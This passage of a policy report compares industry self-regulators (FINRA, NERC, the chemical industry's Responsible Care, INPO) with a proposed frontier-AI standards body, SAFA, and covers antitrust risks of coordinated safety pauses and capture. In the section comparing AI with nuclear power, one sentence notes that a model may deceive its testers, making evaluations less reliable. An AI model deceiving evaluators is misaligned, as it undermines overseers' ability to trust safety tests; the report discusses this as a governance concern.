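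Alpine's wider challenge then failed in the district court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed seven of its eight claims on 23 April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private organisation subordinate to the SEC, which has "plenary power" to modify FINRA's rules and their application (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). The eighth claim, about jury trials, belonged in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine said it would appeal.

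The best argument against Howell's reasoning is that the SEC's power to intervene may mean little if the SEC rarely uses it while a case is under way. Frank Black, a broker in North Carolina, spent about ten years in proceedings before FINRA and the SEC over sanctions of a little more than $70,000. According to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), SEC commissioners usually know nothing of FINRA's investigations and prosecutions as they happen. The group campaigns against agency power and filed a brief supporting Black, so its account is partisan, but the delays are real. The SEC lifted Black's lifetime ban two months after his lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation filed suit. In March 2026 a district judge ruled that his court could no longer hear the case, and Black took his constitutional arguments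 to the Fourth Circuit.

In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines in-house, arguing that raising the constitutional objections with the SEC first would have been "futile" (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*). Smith had made the same argument. FINRA's structure has survived so far, but anyone who copied it for AI would be adopting a design still being challenged in several courts.

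Under this doctrine, Congress could not order every AI developer to obey SAFA without also giving an agency power to change SAFA's rules and review its penalties. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could write binding rules for Meta without such an agency, the arrangement would look a lot like the coal law of 1936. A purely voluntary body avoids the problem because it exercises no federal power. It can expel a member immediately, without approval from the SEC or anyone else, but the expulsion has less effect.

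### NERC before and after the 2003 blackout

Utilities created NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. They wrote standards for operating the grid and relied on one another to follow them. NERC could publish, advise and apply peer pressure. In the late 1990s, as competition between power companies grew, NERC concluded that voluntary compliance was no longer enough and asked Congress to make the standards mandatory. The proposals stalled along with the larger energy bills that contained them.

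On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and the operators did not realise it. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the company's high-voltage lines shut down after touching trees that it had allowed to grow too tall. The remaining lines took on the extra load, which caused another major line to fail shortly after 4:05. Within minutes the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

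A joint US-Canadian task force found in its final report, published in April 2004, that FirstEnergy did not understand the weaknesses of its own system, did not know what was happening that afternoon and had failed to trim its trees. The regional coordinator that should have helped lacked adequate information. Several failures violated NERC's standards. For example, FirstEnergy had not returned its system to a safe condition within 30 minutes of losing a line and had not warned its neighbours. Earlier blackouts had involved similar problems with trees, training and monitoring, but NERC had no power to fine anybody for them. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

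Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency that oversees interstate electricity markets, chose NERC as the official reliability organisation in 2006. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

The law binds every owner, operator and user of the main grid, so NERC's standards apply to companies whether or not they join it. NERC and its regional partners write the standards, audit companies and propose penalties. FERC can approve a standard, send it back or order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but unlike the SEC it can't rewrite the text. The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day and has risen with inflation adjustments to more than $1.5 million. A penalty can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with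 FERC, which gives FERC a chance to step in first. FINRA's fast-track expulsions lacked that safeguard until Alpine sued.

Enforcement changed once the standards became mandatory. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout in February 2008, whereas FirstEnergy had faced no NERC fine for a far larger one. Companies also began reporting so many of their own violations that by 2012 FERC had approved a simplified process for the minor ones. Those reports are evidence that detection improved, but weaker evidence that compliance did, because nobody had kept a comparable count when the standards were voluntary.

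It is harder to establish whether the grid became more reliable. In the two decades after the 2003 blackout, North America had no cascading blackout as large. But the blackouts of 1965 and 2003 were 38 years apart, and the rules were voluntary throughout that period, so two decades without another that large could be luck. Binding standards also did not prevent a blackout in September 2011 that cut off power to 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico.

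Winter weather offers a better comparison, because NERC first gave advice on it and later made rules. After a cold spell in February 2011 caused power cuts in Texas and the Southwest, federal and NERC investigators urged power plants to protect their equipment against freezing. NERC turned this advice into a voluntary guideline. Ten years later a worse storm froze equipment across Texas again, and more than 4.5 million people lost power. Investigators found that many plants had still not taken the precautions. Mandatory cold-weather standards began to take effect in April 2023, and in the severe cold of January 2024 and January 2025 grid operators did not have to cut off customers to keep the system stable. The standards were not the only reason, because the storms differed and operators had also improved their planning and their coordination with gas suppliers.

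### The powers SAFA would lack

Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) reported in September that SAFA had no legal charter yet. The companies can still write one that provides for inspectors, hearing panels and fines, but they cannot give SAFA the following powers of FINRA's:

- **Compulsory membership.** Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to stay in business. Developers need not join SAFA.
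- **Authority over people who never agreed.** FINRA could punish Smith because he controlled a member. SAFA could bind only those who sign up, so a parent company or an executive who had signed nothing would be beyond its reach.
- **Rules with the force of law.** The SEC reviews FINRA's rules in public and can impose changes on it. SAFA's members could weaken a rule by agreement among themselves.
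- **Demands for evidence that a firm can't escape by resigning.** A broker who refuses FINRA's questions risks losing the right to work in the industry. A developer that refused SAFA's could leave and keep its records to itself.
- **Exclusion from the market.** FINRA can bar a broker from the whole industry, and the SEC can take anyone who defies the bar to court. SAFA could not take a developer's model off the market.

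Federal courts also generally give FINRA immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work. Without a statute, SAFA could not count on the same protection if it declared a model unsafe and the developer sued over lost sales.

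## What an industry body can enforce by agreement alone

Without a statute, an industry body has only the powers its members give it, plus any pressure from outsiders such as insurers and customers. Other industries have tried most of the available means of enforcement, and two left long records. American chemical companies relied on gentle pressure, with mixed results. Nuclear power companies inspected one another closely with the backing of a federal regulator, and most observers think this worked.

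### Penalties that members can agree to

The most direct tool is the membership contract. Suppose SAFA's members agree that outside testers get four weeks with each new model, and that any member releasing a model early owes a fixed sum. SAFA's staff would bring the complaint, an arbitrator would hear it, and a US court would normally enforce the award without retrying the case. American courts enforce an amount agreed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if it is simply a punishment. The sum would be difficult to justify as an estimate because SAFA would lose little when a member released an untested model; the risk falls mostly on the public. Members could instead pay a deposit on joining and forfeit it for a breach. A court might call that a penalty too, but the member would have to sue to get its money back.

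A developer can avoid an industry body's rules by never signing the agreement, by bargaining for loose terms, or by resigning before it breaks a rule. A one-year notice period would make resigning less useful, because few developers know a year ahead which launch they will want to rush.

A board can also suspend or expel a member that keeps breaking the rules. An expelled member loses the benefits of membership, such as a vote on the standards or early warning of attacks, but it no longer has to follow any of the rules, and the board loses the member's fees. The chemical industry's association had a policy of removing companies that persistently ignored its safety programme, but it removed none in roughly the first decade, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

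A certification mark gives the body another benefit it can withdraw. SAFA would license a developer to display the mark after it passed an audit, and withdraw the licence if it failed a later one. It could sue a developer that kept using the mark. US trademark law does not let the owner of a certification mark sell the products it certifies or refuse to certify a product that meets the standard, so in principle a developer could earn the mark without joining. A developer can also sell without the mark, and would lose little by doing so unless customers ask for it.

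SAFA would need nobody's consent to publish breaches. It could test any model on public sale and post the results, though a non-member could refuse it the deeper access that members give. The developer's main defence is to dispute the findings, which is easier when it holds most of the evidence. Publicity can also make inspections harder, because members who expect their mistakes to be made public will tell inspectors less.

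### Pressure from insurers, suppliers, investors and buyers

When a policy comes up for renewal, insurers can charge an uncertified developer more, exclude some kinds of damage or refuse to insure it. A developer rich enough to bear its own losses can go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many developers train and run their models. A provider could make compliance with SAFA's standards a term of the contract and cut off a developer that broke them. This would hurt small developers most, since Google and Meta run their own data centres. But a developer that loses one provider can look for another, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in developers they would be policing.

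Investors can attach similar conditions to loans and share purchases. King and Lenox noted that socially responsible funds were already rewarding companies that adopted trade-association standards. But an investor who wants a developer to stay ahead of its rivals may prefer an early launch to a clean audit, and a developer that many investors want to fund can choose among them.

A government department can refuse to buy uncertified models. That would put pressure even on companies that never joined SAFA, but a developer that does not want government contracts can still sell uncertified models to other customers.

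These outsiders all need to know how a developer performed. SAFA would lose most of their help if it kept its findings secret, unless members agreed to let it share them confidentially with insurers and buyers.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share of people with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

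The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as emergency planning, waste and worker safety. They specified which procedures companies should have but set no targets for the results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and King and Lenox pointed out that using less office paper could count. Members assessed their own progress each year in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

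Economists expect a voluntary programme to have several problems. Companies with poor records may join to hide among the good ones (adverse selection). Members may do less than they promised because nobody checks (moral hazard). Companies outside may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it (free-riding).

King and Lenox looked for these effects in the emissions of 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Member companies owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants must by law report releases of listed chemicals. Because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, the researchers gave more weight to those that require emergency reporting at smaller spill sizes, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's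 emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

Large companies, well-known companies and those that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that membership slowed progress is weak. Members may also have appeared to pollute more because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and its progress sped up after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside the programme.

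Responsible Care may still have helped the industry's reputation, as its founders wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one company's accident did to other chemical companies grew after a major crisis and shrank once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. A programme can thus protect its members from the harm of each other's accidents without reducing their pollution.

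The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. But members' plants had more accidents than other plants, in 1.59% of plant-years against 1.12%, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* The estimated benefit therefore depends on a statistical model of how often members' plants would have had accidents if their owners had not joined. The model put that rate at 4.31%, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The effect on fatal accidents was not statistically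 significant.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why safety might improve when pollution did not. Fewer accidents mean lower liability and insurance costs, and managers can prevent some accidents just by being more attentive. Under the programme, chief executives signed the safety reports and faced questions from their peers at quarterly regional meetings. Cutting pollution, however, often means buying new equipment, and for some chemicals no law made the company pay for what it released. This suggests that members of an AI standards body would readily fix security holes that also threaten their own business, but would be slower to accept a rule that delays a profitable model.

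The association made third-party certification mandatory from 2005. King himself regards independent checking as a mark of the more successful programmes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect of the requirement on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, both results give SAFA reason for caution, since it plans to rely on certified auditors.

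### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs, as Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. INPO inspects plants and monitors their data between visits. It collects figures on everything from individual components to a plant's monthly power output, and companies can compare their reactors with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

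The inspections end in ratings that INPO shares with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The executives must attend the meeting where they discuss the ratings. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credited INPO's success to this private criticism among peers. It quoted the chairman of American Electric Power, who said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

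Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But the NRC has powers that INPO lacks. King and Lenox describe two occasions when INPO showed the NRC its private assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect for itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. A utility that ignored INPO therefore risked NRC action as well as embarrassment in front of its peers.

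It also risked its insurance. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, claims that a plant outside INPO would find insurance nearly impossible to get. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the operators of other reactors must contribute through what an NRC report calls retrospective premiums. No law created INPO, as Devanney points out, but the Act gave each of its members a financial stake in the others' safety.

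In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success. Camacho summarises 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. This evidence is harder to interpret than the chemical studies because every plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO has also missed problems, including one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

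INPO now has trouble attracting newcomers. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC was also planning fewer plant inspections, which Nieh justified partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. If the start-ups stay out, the NRC will be relying on a body that some of the least experienced operators have not joined.

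### Whether frontier AI resembles nuclear power

The nuclear utilities had good reason to police one another. An accident at any plant could ruin all of them, and they had little to gain from a neighbour's troubles because regulation limited competition. AI developers share some of this risk, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws on everyone. But a smaller accident might just send the responsible company's customers to a competitor. Developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool. They could create one by contract, with each promising to pay part of the damage caused by another member's model. That would give them a much stronger reason to read each other's safety tests.

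Performance is also easier to observe at a power plant. Reactors produce years of comparable data on shutdowns, equipment failures and radiation doses. A developer can produce test scores, but a model may behave differently once customers connect it to their own software. Some of the most worrying behaviour, such as deceiving a tester, also makes the tests less reliable. SAFA's incident-reporting rules would help if members followed them. In chemicals, King and Lenox could measure what members did only because Congress, after Bhopal, had made plants report their emissions. No federal law requires comparable reporting from AI developers.

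The strongest point in SAFA's favour is that there are few frontier developers. In a large group, each company can hope that others will pay. A few big companies may value the industry's reputation enough to pay for most of the work themselves, and they can see fairly quickly when one of them stops contributing. Responsible Care survived with about 130 members in 1990, out of some 1,500 companies.

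An AI standards body can tolerate fewer outsiders, however, because a single developer with a comparable model could cause the accident that the members fear. A company may also gain by staying out. Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, observed that companies can get benefits such as lobbying from an association without joining it. If SAFA convinced legislators that the industry had the risks under control, Meta would avoid a new law too, without having to wait for tests. Members would then see Meta win their customers while they waited. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* describes how this kind of free-riding can lead companies to leave and an institution to collapse.

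A developer with weak safeguards might join later to look respectable, as heavy polluters joined Responsible Care. SAFA could require an independent test before admission, but a new body short of members would be tempted to make the test easy.

Developers that release model weights are even harder to discipline. Withdrawing a certificate would not recall the copies already downloaded. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, so the certificate would not reliably describe the version in use. Any penalty has to work before release, which requires the developer to have already signed a contract.

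SAFA also lacks a regulator like the NRC. CAISI cannot order a developer to stop, and a one-off measure like June's export-control order against Anthropic gives SAFA no regular way to report a member that ignores it. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a national commission recommended that drilling companies create a self-policing body like INPO to supplement government regulation. Morse calls this supplementary role "key" in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, but SAFA would be created before there was a comparable regulator to supplement.

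### Where a voluntary body has the advantage

A voluntary body can start work before legislators agree on anything, and it can change a test as soon as its members see that models have learned to pass it. The SEC may take 90 days just to decide whether to approve a FINRA rule, and by then Hassabis would want the AI tests revised. SAFA could also try several versions of a rule and drop the bad ones, which is much harder once a legislature has made the rule law.

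An industry body's members know things that officials do not. INPO can send experienced plant operators to inspect other operators, and SAFA could draw on engineers who have trained frontier models. According to an FTC account of antitrust policy, enforcers had neither the resources nor the expertise to fine-tune every market. This gap in expertise is a good reason to let developers help write the tests, but a weaker reason to let them decide who passed.

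Contracts also cross borders more easily than statutes. China's Zhipu.ai could sign the Seoul commitments without a treaty between China and the United States, and a foreign developer could accept SAFA's inspections in the same way. Responsible Care spread to some 60 countries, but many national chemical associations did not require their members to take part, according to *Voluntary Codes*.

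## Antitrust law and the charge of a cartel

Every rule SAFA might adopt would be an agreement between competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, has prohibited contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" since 1890. The legal risk is greatest for the rules that might improve safety most, such as an agreement to hold back dangerous models or to cut off a developer that releases one anyway.

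### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Courts judge most standard-setting agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it benefits customers, for example by making products work together, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Defendants win most of these cases.

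Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. That classification isn't certain. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court instead applied the rule of reason to the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limit on televised college football, because teams cannot play at all unless they agree on some things, though the association still lost. Developers could argue that they too need some common rules to have a product anyone will trust.

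Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good for the public, so an industry cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation.

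Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their loss, and each conspirator is liable for the whole amount. If subscribers proved that an illegal pause had cost them $100 million, any one of the developers could owe $300 million.

### Agreements on tests and agreements on pace

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says the same reasoning could cover warnings about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and incidents. That reasoning does not settle whether competitors may discuss training investment or release dates.

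Common test methods are also fairly safe under antitrust law if each developer decides for itself what to do about the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Each would promise not to keep the other's data, and the reported terms do not require either company to delay a release.

A rule that gives outside testers four weeks with each model delays releases, but a court would probably still apply the rule of reason because the testers need the time. An agreement that nobody will release a new model before March is harder to defend, since the delay serves no particular test. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on capability would be even harder to defend, because the members would be agreeing on how good their products may become.

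David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, takes a more favourable view of safety agreements. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports his argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and qualify as ancillary restraints, which are limits on competition that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument is stronger for a waiting period attached to a shared test than for a bare promise to go slower. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that developers had hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint work on safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a consequence.

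The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed design for a pause. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but there is little reason to expect rivals to stop. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A formal pact among the developers carries the most risk. Notification duties, inspections and penalties would make the pact more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

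Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required. A SAFA rule requiring members to test for at least four weeks would be lawful in this respect, but a rule requiring exactly four weeks might not be, because it would stop members competing on safety.

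### When a standard shuts out a competitor

The Supreme Court has twice dealt with companies that used a safety standard against a rival. *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when the water gets too low. Hydrolevel, a small manufacturer, had won a customer from the dominant company, McDonnell & Miller. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the engineering society's subcommittee on heating boilers. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking the society whether a device like Hydrolevel's met its safety code. The chairman then drafted the society's answer, which suggested that the device was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers. The Court held the society liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though the society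 had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it.

*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. In 1980, a fire-safety association voted on whether to allow it in a model code that many states and cities adopted as law. Producers of steel conduit, a competing product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic conduit's manufacturer $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law.

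The steel producers had claimed the immunity that companies enjoy when they jointly lobby a government, even for a law that would hurt a rival. The Court rejected the claim because the association was private and its voters had a financial interest in the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore generally lobby Congress together, without antitrust liability, for a law that bars untested models. If they imposed the same ban by agreement among themselves, they could be sued under antitrust law.

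Pressure through suppliers carries similar risks. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a heater manufacturer alleged that a trade association had arbitrarily denied it a seal of approval and that gas companies then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Court held that these facts, if true, would violate Section 1. Cloud providers that agreed with SAFA's members to refuse uncertified developers would be in much the same position as the gas companies. A provider that made the decision alone would face less risk. SAFA could usually expel a member that broke its rules, because courts apply the rule of reason to expulsions unless the body controls something that competitors need.

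### What the 2004 Act protects

Congress responded to the risk of such lawsuits with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to a standards organisation's work, including its use of a standard to certify products. If the organisation has notified the Justice Department and the FTC of that work, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss from the organisation, rather than triple that amount.

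To qualify, an organisation must work by consensus, with open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. A body controlled by three large developers would struggle to show that balance. The Act also excludes price-fixing, market division and exchanges of commercial information that the standard does not require.

The companies that take part get much less protection. The Act's definition of a standards organisation excludes its participants, so SAFA might owe ordinary damages while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still faced triple damages for the same rule. A related law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, protects companies in joint research ventures, and a shared test laboratory might qualify. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it would not cover a pause in training. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing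 Agreements* describes the protection in existing laws as only partial.

FINRA's predecessors had stronger protection because a federal agency supervised them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an investor could not use antitrust law to challenge the exchange's fixed commissions, since Congress had given the SEC power to review them. Informal approval from officials does not give this protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if government employees had tacitly approved their price scheme. If the White House did tell the three developers to agree on standards among themselves, as 李 reported, they could not use that as a defense in court.

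### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem when he called for a slower pace on 12 September. He wrote that the government did not need to join the developers' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

OpenAI disagreed that an antitrust exemption was needed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Sam Altman said the company did not have to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Chris Lehane said the three companies could talk about safety without a waiver. He is probably right, but he did not address the harder question of whether they can promise one another to go slower.

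The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also saw no need to exempt AI companies from existing law. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate work on safety and security was already legal.

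The Justice Department was more welcoming. On 17 September Stanley Woodward, who was running its antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" for a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Some senators had already tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

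Most of the antitrust experts who contributed anonymously to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance instead. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many people it asked, but the experts' preference fits what current and former antitrust officials have said. SAFA could, for example, ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on its draft rules, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. Such a letter gives some reassurance, and a court may find its reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

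On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to a slowdown when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that slower progress reduces the value of a subscription. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own.

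The plaintiffs have a good legal argument about pauses but may struggle to prove that anyone agreed to one. Three executives can endorse a rival's essay without promising him or one another anything. The subscribers must also show that they lost something. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes another consumer case, over Google's default-search agreements, which a federal judge dismissed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that they would have had better search engines without the agreements. The update, published on 8 November, mentions no ruling in the AI case.

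### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. In frontier AI, the argument starts from the fixed cost of compliance, which weighs more on small developers. If outside testing costs $20 million a model, testing one model a year adds 0.1% to the costs of a developer that spends $20 billion a year and 20% to the costs of one that spends $100 million. Delay also hurts small companies more, because they may have only a few weeks before a larger one matches their model. Large developers already run safety teams and commission outside tests, so rules based on their current practice would cost them little.

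AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences whether and when a competitor's model can clear it. This does not require bad faith, because engineers naturally regard the risks they have studied as serious and the methods they already use as adequate.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies" protected by an antitrust waiver. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, went further and called the waiver request a pretext for a cartel, Clubic reports. Gomez competes with these companies and Sacks is an investor, but their interests do not make the argument wrong.

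Supporters of common rules usually reply first that small developers can be exempted. Hassabis's proposal would leave out models below a capability threshold, and Amodei has repeatedly said that regulation should spare smaller companies away from the frontier, according to Lawfare. An exemption helps most start-ups, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier, which is the company incumbents have most reason to fear. SAFA could reduce that problem by charging for tests in proportion to revenue.

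Open membership would give challengers a say in the rules, but the steel producers in *Allied Tube* won their vote because anyone could join. A standards body therefore also needs to stop one group from outvoting everyone else, for instance by dividing votes among developers, customers, independent scientists and the public.

The best reply is public oversight. An agency that can reject or rewrite a rule can judge whether its benefit to safety justifies its harm to competitors. Sacks opposes public oversight too. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in August that a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Long delays are a risk, and agencies can be captured as well, but rejecting both a private body and a public one leaves each developer to judge its own models.

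### What would make the charge more or less plausible

The charge of a cartel would be weak against a standards body that published its test criteria and the reasons for them, and tested any developer's model on the same terms. It could still keep the test questions secret. The body's own staff would handle confidential information, so that members never saw one another's training plans or launch dates. A developer that failed would get a prompt explanation and could appeal to people who do not work for its competitors. The body would then publish the result and let the developer decide whether to release the model.

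The cartel charge would be stronger if the founders held most of the votes, or if they moved the threshold shortly before a rival's launch. Rules that outsiders must obey but had no part in writing would also strengthen it. The reported plan to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first evaluations spares them the cost of testing, but they may later face rules their competitors wrote if SAFA settles its standards in the meantime. A common release calendar or a joint refusal to supply uncertified developers would be the strongest evidence, even if the members cited safety as the reason.

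## The White House accord and its outside auditors

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 raises fewer antitrust problems than SAFA, because each signatory company promised to control its own models and none promised to wait for a rival. President Trump signed it with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI (part of SpaceX), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The one-page text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

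The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Zuckerberg had argued for in place of industry-wide coordination. He called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

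### Four layers of control

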